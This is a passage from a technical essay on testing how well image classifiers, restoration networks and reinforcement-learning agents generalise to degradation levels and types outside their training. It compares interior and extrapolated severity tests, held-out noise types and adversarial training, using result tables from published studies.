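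Some exceptions are due to the scale. If level 3 isn't really between levels 2 and 4, there is no reason to expect its score to fall between theirs. In a later experiment with continuously varying levels, Becker and colleagues left out glass blur because its settings don't increase consistently from one level to the next. They also dropped pixelation and snow because, in a check on 50 images, a higher level didn't always make the image less like the original.

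*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) seems to challenge this argument, because it concludes that severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. It tested 11 models that answer questions about images, using 42 types of degradation at three levels and seven on-or-off changes, such as flipping the image. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, mild glass blur lowered the scores of nine of the models by 8.1 points on average, while a severe reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6.

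However, that comparison is between types, and the bracket depends only on scores falling as severity increases within a type. The bracket would still hold even if every level of glass blur lowered scores more than every level of darkness. Saxena and colleagues do point out that robustness benchmarks often assume scores fall with severity, and that this assumption may not hold for models that combine images and language.

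Small reversals within a type would matter little anyway. On MMBench, most types of degradation at the low level reduce a model's score by a point or less. Each score comes from 869 questions, so its random error is also about a point, and a nearly flat curve will often rise and fall slightly by chance. The bracket is then off by a point or so, which hardly changes what an interior test can show.

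### When an interior test is informative

The score at a held-out level is expected to fall between the scores at the two neighbouring training levels, so a test there is more informative when those levels are widely spaced and their scores differ more. If a classifier scores 88% at one training level and 50% at the next, its score at a level between them could fall anywhere in a 38-point range.

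Testing a held-out level between two trained levels is more informative when the score drops sharply somewhere between them. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, reports that two of its models, PFNet and ZoomNet, got much worse between levels 3 and 4 of blur. If developers train on levels 3 and 5 and the score still collapses somewhere between them, only a test at level 4 will show whether that level comes before or after the collapse. The test is useful for this even though the level 4 score may still lie between the scores at levels 3 and 5.

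Sometimes the score at a held-out level falls completely outside the bracket. In one clear example, *Deep Network Interpolation for Continuous Imagery Effect Transition* (2018) trained a network to remove noise from photographs, using noise levels of 20 and 60 (about 0.08 and 0.24 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The scores below, in decibels (dB), measure how close the cleaned image is to the original, and higher is better. The last row gives the scores of separate networks, each trained on the level it is tested on.

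| Noise level | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on 20 and 60 | 32.36 | 23.86 | 21.90 | 27.34 | 27.14 |
| Networks trained on each level | 32.38 | 30.39 | 29.01 | 27.98 | 27.18 |

The bracket for the first network runs from 27.14 to 32.36 dB. At level 40, the network scores 5.2 dB below the bottom of the bracket, so its squared error is roughly three times what it is at level 60, even though there is less noise to remove. A second version of the network, with a common extra step that rescales its internal values, also scored lower at levels 30 and 40 than at level 60, although by less.

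The score at level 50 is just inside the bracket. A team that had held out only level 50 would have reported a pass and missed the failure at 30 and 40. So a pass at one interior level doesn't guarantee a pass even at other levels in the same interval.

The same paper avoided this failure by blending the weights of two networks, one trained on level 20 and a copy of it trained further on level 60. With the best blend for each level, the scores at 30, 40 and 50 were 29.84, 28.28 and 27.67, all inside the bracket. The two training levels therefore held enough information to handle the levels between them, but ordinary training on both together didn't use it. Perhaps the network trained on both had learned to recognise two amounts of noise and to remove one or the other.

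Image restoration networks may be especially prone to this because they have to remove the right amount of noise, whereas a classifier only has to choose the right label and may do so even with a bad estimate of the noise level. Developers still train restoration networks on a few spaced levels. *Learning to Restore More* (2026) trains on noise at 15, 25 and 50 and tests unseen levels only at 60 and 100, so it doesn't test any level between 25 and 50.

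Compression can cause a similar problem. JPEG rounds the components of an image to multiples of a step size set by the quality level, so each level leaves a slightly different pattern. *Modulating Image Restoration with Continual Levels via Adaptive Feature Modification Layers* (2019) describes restoration models trained at fixed qualities such as 20 and 30, while real files may have a quality of 27 or 34. When the model and the file don't match, the restored image tends to be too sharp or too smooth. A model that has learned the patterns of 20 and 30 may handle 27 badly, even though 27 lies between them.

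A model can also memorise one particular setting. Gao and Grauman (2016), in *On-Demand Learning for Deep Image Restoration*, trained a network to fill a missing square of 32 by 32 pixels at the centre of a 64-by-64 image. The network did this very well, but failed when the square was slightly off centre or only 10 by 10 pixels. The smaller hole removes about 2% of the image instead of 25%, so it should be much easier to fill. This shows that training on a fixed setting can reverse the usual relation between level and score, although it isn't an interior test because the training used only one size. They found similar problems when they trained on a single level of noise or blur.

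Rotation has a different problem because its scale is circular. Suppose developers train on photographs turned by 10° and by 350°. 180° lies between these numbers, so an upside-down photograph would count as a held-out interior level, although both trained angles are almost upright. Accuracy can fall as the photograph turns over and recover as it comes back round, so the score at 180° needn't lie between the two trained scores. Ord makes the related point that on the surface of a sphere, it isn't obvious which side of a closed boundary is the inside. The test at 180° would probably be hard. In the MMBench results of Saxena and colleagues, flipping an image top to bottom did more damage than 39 of the 42 graded types at their highest level.

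### Training on levels 3 and 5, testing on 4

The study by Becker and colleagues includes a deliberate test of unseen intermediate levels. It needs careful reading because the models under test predict how another model will behave, rather than detecting people or classifying images.

That other model is the person detector, which stays fixed throughout. It draws boxes around possible people and gives each box a confidence score, and the user ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more people but produces more false alarms. A second model, the monitor, takes the detector's internal response to one unlabelled image as input and predicts three curves that describe this trade-off for all images with the same degradation.

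In the first test, the monitors trained on clean images and on levels 3 and 5 of 17 types of degradation, then predicted the curves for level 4. The error is the average gap between the predicted and measured curves.

| Prediction for level 4 | Error |
|---|---|
| The average training curves, whatever the image | 0.1275 |
| Learned monitors, level 4 held out | 0.078 to 0.099 |
| A learned monitor with level 4 in its training | 0.053 |
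| Average of the measured curves at levels 3 and 5 of the correct type | 0.031 |

The last row supports the bracketing argument. The detector's behaviour at level 4 was close to the midpoint of its behaviour at levels 3 and 5, so anyone who knew the type of degradation and those two results could predict it well. The interior test was worth running for the monitors, because they had to infer the condition from a single image and did so less accurately at a level they hadn't trained on. The monitor in the third row had an error of 0.085 when level 4 was missing from its training, about 60% more than when it was included.

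A second test, which the researchers specified in advance, used levels 1, 3 and 5 for training and levels 2 and 4 for testing. The learned monitors were again better overall, with errors of 0.055 to 0.071 against 0.110 for the simple average. But each did worse than the simple average on 9 to 12 of the 34 combinations of type and level. The largest failure was on contrast at level 4, where one monitor had an error of 0.129 against 0.026 for the simple average.

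In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues trained monitors on ten strengths of each type and on some pairs of types. One monitor blended stored curves from the training conditions, while another computed the curves directly. On 60 new strengths between the trained ones, the blending monitor was more accurate in 98% of cases. On 650 new combinations of types and strengths, the direct monitor had the lower average error, especially for pairs that never occurred together in training. It was more accurate in only 46% of these combinations, but its average was lower because it avoided large errors. An evaluator who tested only between the trained strengths would have preferred the blending monitor, despite its higher average error on new combinations.

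### What a failure tells the evaluator

Failure at a held-out level inside the training range is strong evidence that a model doesn't generalise, but a pass is only weak evidence that it does. The Bayes table doesn't fully show this because it groups all specialists together, and a few of them may handle only the exact levels they trained on, like the denoising network above.

Suppose 2 of the 75 percentage points given to specialists belong to such memorisers, which pass an interior test with probability 0.22. All other models pass with probability 0.97, which keeps the specialists' overall pass rate at 0.95. A memoriser is 26 times as likely to fail as any other model (0.78 against 0.03). One failure raises the chance that the team has a memoriser from 2% to 35%, and the team should test more levels inside the range before it asks about motion blur. A pass lowers that chance to about 0.5%,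 but the chance that the classifier is a generalist is still about 25%.

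## Levels beyond the training range

When a test level is stronger than any used in training, scores at the trained levels can set an upper limit on the result but not a lower one. The invented classifier scored 81% at σ = 0.20, the heaviest noise in its training. If more noise never helps, its score at σ = 0.30 could be anything from chance level to 81%, while its score at σ = 0.15 had to fall within a five-point range because there are trained levels on both sides.

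The team could try to predict the score at σ = 0.30 by continuing the curve. Accuracy fell by 2 points between σ = 0.10 and 0.15, and by 3 points between 0.15 and 0.20. It would reach 75% at σ = 0.30 if it kept falling by 3 points per step, or 72% if each drop were one point larger than the last. The classifier actually scored 62%, which the team could learn only by running the test. Real detectors can show a similar bend. Two camouflage detectors in *COD10K-C* got much worse between blur levels 3 and 4, and would probably have looked safer to a team that stopped at level 3.

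However, the type of degradation is still familiar, which limits what a pass can show. A specialist in Gaussian noise may have learned to average out random differences between neighbouring pixels, which also helps when the differences are larger. Suppose a generalist passes at σ = 0.30 with probability 0.8 and a specialist with probability 0.5. A pass then raises the probability that the model is a generalist from 25% to 35%. In the previous section's example, a pass at σ = 0.15 raised it to 25.4%, and a pass on an unseen type of degradation raised it to 70%.

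A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. The model may fail because the level is unfamiliar, or because it is so strong that the image retains little of the information needed to answer. Comparing the model with one trained on the tested level helps distinguish between these explanations.

### Fixed, random and extreme settings

An early and unusually clear design for such tests comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns to control something by trial and error. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) took six simulated control tasks and varied physical properties such as the mass of a pendulum or the friction in a robot's joints. These changes alter the task itself, and some make it easier, so they are not strictly degradations.

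Each task has three versions. The last column shows the settings for Pendulum, in which the agent has to hold a pendulum upright.

| Version | How the simulation sets each parameter | Pendulum's length and mass |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic (D) | Always the default value | 1 |
| Random (R) | A new value each episode, from an interval around the default | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Extreme (E) | A new value each episode, from two intervals on either side of the random one | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 |

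The simulation draws length and mass separately, so in the extreme version (E) both are always extreme. A pendulum of ordinary length and extreme mass appears in neither R nor E. The researchers chose the intervals by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E.

They trained agents on each version and tested them on all three, which gives nine train-test pairs. Training lasted 15,000 episodes and each test 1,000. They recorded how often the agent met a fixed goal, such as keeping the pendulum within 60° of vertical for the last 100 of 200 time steps. They then reduced the nine success rates to three scores:

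- Default is the success rate after training and testing on D.
- Interpolation is the success rate after training and testing on R.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on D and tested on R, trained on D and tested on E, and trained on R and tested on E.

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, and low values pull it down. Success rates of 90%, 60% and 30% have an ordinary mean of 60% but a geometric mean of 54.5%. A single zero makes the score zero.

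The Interpolation score measures performance on new episodes at settings covered in training, because training on R draws values from the whole interval and holds out no interior level. The Extrapolation score combines results from agents trained on R and agents trained on D, but only those trained on R have a training range of any width, since D is a single point. An agent trained on R might therefore do well on E and still have a poor Extrapolation score because agents trained on D did badly. Subtracting an R-trained agent's success rate on E from its success rate on R would be a cleaner measure of how much performance drops outside the training range, but the paper's results tables give only the three combined scores.

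The table below gives those scores in percent, averaged over the six tasks. A2C and PPO are general-purpose learning methods. After a warm-up, EPOpt learns only from the worst tenth of its episodes. RL² feeds the agent its recent actions and rewards so that it can adapt to the current task. A recurrent network, unlike a feed-forward one, keeps a memory of earlier steps.

| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
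|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Recurrent | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Recurrent | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
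| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Extrapolation is below Interpolation in all ten rows, although about half the rows mean little because those agents rarely learned even the default tasks. Among the agents that did learn, the ranking changes outside the training range. EPOpt with PPO has the best Interpolation score by more than 8 points, but plain A2C has the best Extrapolation score. A2C's lead is only 4.4 points, and EPOpt's score varied by nearly 6 points (one standard deviation) between runs, so it's not certain that A2C is better. But EPOpt clearly doesn't keep its large Interpolation advantage. Packer and colleagues concluded that the plain methods generalised better overall than the methods designed for generalisation.

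On single tasks, agents with similar scores inside the training range can score very differently outside it, so the first score can reveal little about the second. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged walking robot, PPO with a feed-forward network scored 95.0% on Interpolation and 38.5% on Extrapolation. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, A2C scored 100% on Interpolation and 93.6% on Extrapolation.

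### When the extreme settings are easier

On MountainCar, another of the six tasks, some agents did better outside their training range than inside it. The agent pushes a car left or right and has to get it to the top of a hill within 110 time steps. The simulation varies the strength of the push and the mass of the car.

| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
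| A2C | Feed-forward | 79.8 | 84.1 | 89.7 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 95.9 | 74.8 | 89.8 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |

Packer and colleagues suspected that the extreme version consisted mostly of easy settings. A light car with a strong push gets up the hill in a few steps, even if the agent has had little or no training on that setting. To check, they took agents trained on the default setting and mapped their results across the random and extreme settings. The agents did better in the extreme regions, the largest of which had a strong push. In the same map for Pendulum, agents did worse in the extreme regions.

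Distance from the training data and difficulty therefore differ. They are easy to confuse in tests that use noise or blur, because a higher level is usually both further from training and harder. If a model fails at σ = 0.30, either could be the reason. If it passes far outside its training range, the evaluator should check that the test was hard for models without the relevant training. If it wasn't, the pass may resemble the one on MountainCar.

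### Training at one level and testing at others

Recent experiments have given conflicting results on how far the benefit of training extends beyond the trained level. The most striking positive result comes from Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They trained a very small language model (4 million parameters) to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then replaced some of the numbers with zeros, always leaving the last one intact, and fine-tuned copies of the model to predict the correct numbers anyway. They trained each copy at one corruption rate, the share of numbers replaced.

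Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were wrong. After fine-tuning with 50% of the numbers wrong, its accuracy did not fall that far until 90% were wrong, and its accuracy on intact sequences hardly changed (from 0.999 to 0.997). Fine-tuning at 70% and 90% improved tolerance less than fine-tuning at 50% did, and lowered accuracy on intact sequences to 0.922 and 0.600 respectively.

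Part of this result may still be due to coverage. A model of this kind is trained to predict each number from the ones before it, and a 50% damage rate for a whole sequence leaves some stretches with much heavier damage. In a sequence of 150 numbers with half replaced by zeros, at least eight of the first ten are zeros about one time in twenty. The model may therefore have been trained on stretches with 80% damage or more.

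The same arithmetic suggests why a 90% rate did harm. At that rate, the first ten numbers are all zeros about a third of the time, and the next number can't be determined from ten zeros. The fine-tuning data also contained no intact sequences, which are easy but very far from 90% damage. A model can also fail below its training range, as Gao and Grauman's image-filling network did with a smaller hole.

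The result is less clear for a general-purpose language model. Garg and Beck also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions with words deleted, replaced or misspelled, or with irrelevant sentences inserted. Fine-tuning generally helped, most clearly on reading comprehension and less on multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, but no single rate was best. Irrelevant sentences had done little damage even before fine-tuning.

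Training at one level can also fail to generalise to other levels. *MambaSplit* (2026) presents a network that separates two overlapping structures in a microscope image. When the researchers trained it only on equal mixtures of the two, its output at other mixing ratios was up to about 11 dB worse than when they trained it across ratios. A gap of 11 dB means more than twelve times the squared error. Removing the part of the network that adjusts for the ratio worsened the output by less than 1 dB, as long as training had covered the ratios. The paper therefore treats the 11 dB gap as a measure of training coverage.

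*From Snow to Rain* compares training on mild snow or rain (level 2) with training on the strongest level (level 5). The researchers trained small classifiers on 19,610 clean images of traffic signs, each paired with a copy degraded to one of these levels by a neural network that had learned to add snow or rain. They tested the classifiers at every level from 0 to 5.

With snow, as one might expect, training at level 5 gave higher accuracy at level 5 than training at level 2, by 2 to 3 points for two of the training methods. A team could regard those points as the accuracy lost by testing beyond the training range. Rain gave the opposite result. The scores below are for rain at level 5, where a classifier trained only on clean images scored 57.9%.

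| How the researchers chose the rain in the training copies | Trained at level 2 | Trained at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| By searching for rain that the classifier found hard | 70.2% | 62.8% |

The classifiers trained at level 2 scored about 7 points higher at level 5 than those trained at level 5. The paper suggests that the best training level depends on the type of degradation. Another possible explanation is that the generated level 5 rain didn't look much like the benchmark's, since different software produced them. Either way, training at the tested level doesn't guarantee the best score there. The study covers only one dataset and one small network, so the result for rain may not generalise.

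Researchers had met a similar trade-off in speech several years earlier. Mohamed and Schuller (2020), in *I have vxxx bxx connexxxn!*, studied a program that estimates a speaker's emotions from audio when a bad connection drops parts of the recording. They simulated the connection with two probabilities. If the current frame of audio arrives, the next one arrives too with probability p_N. If the current frame is lost, the next one is lost too with probability p_L. The expected share of lost frames is

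(1 − p_N) / (2 − p_L − p_N)

Mohamed and Schuller tested one model at all loss rates after it had been trained only on light loss, with p_N of at least 2/3 and p_L below 1/3. For those settings, the formula gives at most one third of frames lost. At loss rates below 50%, the model did nearly as well as models trained on matching conditions, so the benefit of training extended somewhat beyond the training range. At higher rates, it still had some advantage over a model trained on clean audio.

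Broader training reduced performance on clean audio. The scores below measure agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect. Arousal is how excited the speaker sounds, and valence is how positive they sound.

| Training audio | Arousal, clean test | Valence, clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.789 | 0.529 |
| Light loss | 0.769 | 0.503 |
| All loss rates mixed | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Frequent, long gaps | 0.430 | 0.176 |

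As with the number sequences, training on the heaviest damage hurt clean performance, while training on moderate damage kept most of it and also helped at higher levels of damage. Developers may therefore have good reason to leave the heaviest damage out of training, which makes tests beyond the training range more useful to them.

### Why "level 5" is not a unit

In the formula for lost frames, the same loss rate can come with different gap lengths. With p_N = p_L = 0.5, half the frames are lost, in gaps that last 2 frames on average. With p_N = p_L = 0.9, half are still lost, but the average gap lasts 10 frames. A model trained on short gaps would be outside its training range in the second case.

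Level numbers for images can mislead in the same way. The group that trained monitors for a person detector also measured how much 59 degradations from three software tools change an image at each of their five levels (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*). One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares the degraded image with the original pixel by pixel. It is given in decibels, and a lower value means stronger damage.

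| Degradation and tool | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur, ARNIQA | no change | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
| Elastic stretching, ImageNet-C style | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Jitter, ARNIQA | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

ARNIQA is a system for judging image quality, and its levels are meant to differ visibly to people rather than to defeat classifiers. Its Gaussian blur at level 3 is about as strong as ImageNet-C's at level 1. If a team trains on ImageNet-C blur up to level 2 and tests on ARNIQA blur at level 4, the test is at the edge of the training range by this measure, even though its level number is two higher.

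The first two levels of elastic stretching distort the image more than the other three. If a team trains on levels 1 and 2 and tests on level 5, the test images are less distorted than any in training, even though the level number is far beyond the training range. ARNIQA's jitter doesn't get stronger at all as the level rises, so a model trained at level 1 would pass at level 5 without any generalisation.

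The measured strength of a distortion can depend heavily on the measure. Becker and colleagues also used LPIPS, which compares images through the internal values of a trained network, and SSIM, which compares local structure. ARNIQA's blur at level 3 roughly matches the other tool's level 1 on both PSNR and LPIPS (the LPIPS values are 0.161 and 0.171, where higher means more damage), but their values on the scale 1 − SSIM are 0.081 and 0.003. Evaluators should choose the measure before they look at the model's scores, or they could pick whichever one puts the test furthest outside the range.

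These measures also do not show how hard an image is for a model. As with MountainCar, a large measured change does not have to mean a hard test. Brightening a photograph changes almost every pixel and produces a very low PSNR (9.4 dB at level 5 of the ImageNet-C version), but the objects may still be easy to recognise. Becker and colleagues likewise treat their measurements as descriptions of the image, not predictions of task difficulty.

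### Extending a scale past its last level

Five levels may not be enough to find the point at which a model breaks down. According to Becker and colleagues, object detectors can stay fairly stable over the usual five levels and then get much worse beyond them. Their software can extend the scale by working with measured strength instead of the level number. The procedure has these steps:

1. Choose a degradation, a tool and a set of clean images.
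2. Apply the degradation at level 1 to every image, measure the difference between each clean image and its degraded copy, and average the results.
3. Repeat this for the other levels. The averages form a curve that links each level number to a measured strength.
4. Use the curve to set reference levels in measured strength, with a fixed step between them.
5. Add further levels by continuing with the same step.
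6. Look for a setting of the tool that produces each new strength.

In symbols, if L_K is the strongest reference level and Δ is the step, the new levels are

L_(K+m) = L_K + m × Δ, for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on

Suppose an evaluator sets five reference levels for blur, at PSNRs of 34, 31, 28, 25 and 22 dB. PSNR falls as damage increases, so continuing in 3 dB steps puts level 6 at 19 dB and level 7 at 16 dB. These levels are invented, but ARNIQA's actual strongest Gaussian blur averages 21.3 dB, so it can't produce level 6 or level 7.

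Different levels often end up at the same setting, because most tools offer only a few fixed settings. In the paper's example with Gaussian blur, levels 6 to 10 all end up at the tool's maximum. An evaluator who plotted a model's accuracy against level would see a flat line from 6 to 10 and might mistake it for robustness, when the images were equally blurred at all five levels. Becker and colleagues therefore interpret such a level as a sign that the tool doesn't cover stronger damage, and they use extended levels only for diagnosis.

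They also describe how to get stronger effects by applying the degradation at level 5 and then again at a lower level. They recommend reporting these results separately, because two rounds of blur or compression do not correspond to any level on the original scale.

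## Types of degradation absent from training

Researchers have often trained a model on some types of degradation and tested it on others, and they disagree about how much training on one type helps with another.

### Two kinds of noise

The starkest negative result comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). The researchers sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a different selection of degradations. For comparison, they showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick a category.

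During training, the software drew the level of each degradation from the same list that the tests used. Every test on a trained type therefore used new photographs at a trained level, which is the easiest of the six positions.

The two most revealing types are both noise. In these tests, uniform noise adds a random number between −0.35 and 0.35 to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns a random 20% of the pixels black or white. The table gives accuracy in percent.

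| Training images | Clean colour | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour | 96.7 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Eight conditions, without uniform noise | 95.5 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
| Eight conditions, without salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9 | 71.5 | 13.6 |
| (People) | 88.5 | 45.6 | not measured |

A network trained on uniform noise beat people by about 35 points on that noise but performed at chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which looks much the same to a human eye. Training on eight conditions at once, including clean and greyscale photographs, hardly changed this. Both networks trained this way scored above 70% on every condition in their training and no more than 13.6% on the noise left out.

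The network trained on uniform noise also failed on clean colour photographs. Its training images were grey, with contrast cut to 30% before the noise was added, so none had full colour and contrast. But a lack of clean photographs in training can't explain the failure on salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained seven more networks, each half on uniform noise and half on another type of image, which for one network was clean colour photographs. None of the seven scored above 6.3% on salt-and-pepper noise.

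Doubling the training time on uniform noise also failed to improve accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, which stayed at 6.2%, although accuracy on uniform noise rose from 80.3% to 89.8%. The in-corpus drop can evidently shrink a good deal while the out-of-corpus drop stays the same.

An apparent success in the same experiment is probably due to coverage. At 5% contrast, the network trained only on clean photographs scored 13.1%, and the one trained half on clean photographs and half on photographs with uniform noise scored 46.3%. Every image with uniform noise had its contrast cut to 30% first, so the second network had trained on reduced contrast, although the names of the training conditions don't show this. For that network, the 5% test was closer to a level beyond the training range than to a new type of degradation.

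An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), took networks already trained on clean photographs and fine-tuned them on degraded ones. In these preliminary experiments too, training on uniform noise didn't help with salt-and-pepper noise.

### All but one of 31 types

Eight training conditions might be too few. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, trained on 30. Their benchmark applies 15 types of degradation, chosen from a pool of 31, to MNIST, a set of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. For each of the 31 types, they took a small network trained on clean digits, fine-tuned it on the other 30 types and tested it on the one left out.

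Training the network on 30 types of degradation raised average accuracy on the type left out from 90.4% to 91.7%. Fine-tuning it on all 31 types raised that accuracy to 98.0%. Training on the other 30 types therefore gave about a sixth of the improvement that training on all 31 did (1.3 points compared with 7.6).

The average hides large effects in both directions. These are the biggest changes among the 15 benchmark types, in percent correct.

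| Type left out | Clean training | Trained on the other 30 | Trained on all 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (digit shifted sideways or up and down) | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| Edge outlines only | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Zigzag lines drawn over the digit | 91.8 | 96.1 | 97.9 |
| Scale (digit resized) | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 |
| Stripe (a vertical band inverted) | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 |

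Accuracy on translated digits rose by 31 points, perhaps because the other 30 types include rotation, shearing and resizing, which also move parts of the digit. When translation was left out of training, accuracy on the other 14 types fell by 0.6 points on average. Accuracy on fog was as high when fog was left out as when it was included, so for this network, training on the other types seems to have been enough to handle fog.

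However, training on a similar type of degradation doesn't guarantee better accuracy. The stripe test inverts black and white in a band down the middle of the image, and one of the 30 training types inverts the whole image. Accuracy on stripes still fell by 16 points. Perhaps the network had learned to handle images that were wholly inverted or wholly normal, but not a mixture of the two.

### What noise training improved

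The ResNet-50 experiments by Rusak and colleagues suggest the opposite. Overall accuracy outside the noise family rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, averaged over 12 types. The table breaks down this average and adds impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise. It also includes a network trained on speckle noise, which affects bright pixels more than dark ones and is one of the extra types in ImageNet-C. All figures are percent correct, averaged over five severity levels.

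| Test type | Clean training | With speckle noise | With Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 24 | 49 | 57 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 | 32 | 38 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 40 | 43 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 36 | 42 |
| Snow | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| Frost | 38 | 41 | 44 |
| Fog | 46 | 46 | 44 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Contrast | 39 | 41 | 39 |
| Elastic stretching | 45 | 47 | 50 |
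| Pixelation | 45 | 49 | 55 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 58 | 62 |

Training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on some types of degradation other than noise. Accuracy rose by 7 points on average on the four blurs, and by about 10 on pixelation and JPEG compression. It did not change on brightness or contrast and fell slightly on fog.

The speckle column conflicts most directly with the work of Geirhos and colleagues. Rusak and colleagues found that training on speckle noise doubled accuracy on impulse noise, whereas in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, training on one noise did not improve accuracy on the other. The experiments differ in at least three ways. Rusak and colleagues kept half of every training batch clean, fine-tuned an already trained network (they got worse results when training from scratch), and used weaker noise, which is the difference they stress.

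Neither clean images nor fine-tuning seems to be a sufficient explanation alone, since Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on a set in which half the images were clean, and an earlier version of their work used fine-tuning. The noise also differed greatly in strength. Uniform noise between −0.35 and 0.35 has a standard deviation of about 0.20, and on an image with 30% contrast it is roughly as damaging as noise with σ = 0.67 on a full-contrast image. The strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has σ = 0.38. Noise strength is therefore the most likely explanation. When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same ResNet-50 with different values of σ, the benefit varied greatly and was largest at about 0.5.

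Strong noise also makes a benefit harder to see, because if a model scores at chance without training on degraded images, the test can detect only a large transfer. The network trained on clean photographs was already guessing when Geirhos and colleagues tested it on noise, so training on other degradations could have helped somewhat and still left the score near 6%. ResNet-50 started at 24% on impulse noise with 1,000 categories, far above chance, so even a small gain or loss would have shown.

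Noise training can also reduce the drop on a type of degradation absent from training and still leave a large one. On motion blur, ResNet-50 scored about 37 points below its clean score before training with Gaussian noise and 33 points below after it. The invented classifier's 35-point drop on motion blur therefore doesn't show that its noise training failed to help. To find out, the team would have to test the same classifier trained without noise.

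### Training against attacks

Developers can also train a model on adversarial examples. At each step, software searches for the small change to an image that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed image. Developers might hope that training against the worst small changes would help with all the milder ones.

Adversarial training did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-C for the models that Rusak and colleagues examined. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.1%, ten points below the ordinary version. Part of that gap comes from its lower accuracy on clean images, which was 60.5% against 75.2%. Subtracting each model's ImageNet-C score from its clean score separates the loss due to corruption from the difference in clean accuracy.

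| Type | Drop, ordinary ResNet-50 | Drop, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 22 points | 4 points |
| Pixelation | 30 | 7 |
| Defocus blur | 37 | 39 |
| Contrast | 36 | 53 |
| Fog | 29 | 55 |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the performance drop under JPEG compression, barely changed the drop under defocus blur and almost doubled the drop under fog. Testing only on compression would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about the method from testing only on fog.

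*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies this kind of training on a much larger scale. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained image models on six fairly small datasets, using two forms of adversarial training and three training schedules, which makes 1,440 combinations. During fine-tuning, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. They then tested the models on 12 types of attack and 11 types of common degradation, such as blur, snow and compression.

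The best combination used a large convolutional network pretrained on labelled photographs. Its accuracy averaged about 66% across the six datasets and five test conditions: clean images, three groups of attacks and the common degradations. On two of the datasets, the best combination scored above 80% in all five conditions.

These scores are good, but only some of the tests were outside the training data. Four of the 12 attacks have the same limit as the attacks used in training. Fine-tuning also randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, so training partly covered two of the 11 common degradations. Five of the 40 starting models had been trained on LAION, which includes blurred and compressed web images.

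The study also combines the 11 common degradations into a single score, which could hide very poor performance on one of them. Fog, the type on which the earlier adversarially trained networks did worst, isn't among the 11. The study cycles through the degradations, applying one to each test image, so a test set of 1,000 images has about 90 per type, enough to show only large differences between types.

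The researchers also checked whether models that do well in one group do well in the others. Across the 80 models on the longest schedule, the average correlation between groups was 0.80. This suggests that robustness is partly a general quality of the model. However, because clean accuracy is one of the groups, the correlation may just reflect that some models recognise objects better than others whatever the condition. The average also ignores the sign of each correlation, so a strong negative correlation between two groups would raise it as much as a strong positive one. The study mainly compares methods of adversarial fine-tuning and doesn't include the same models fine-tuned without attacks, so the scores can't show how much the attacks helped.

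### Five trained and five held out

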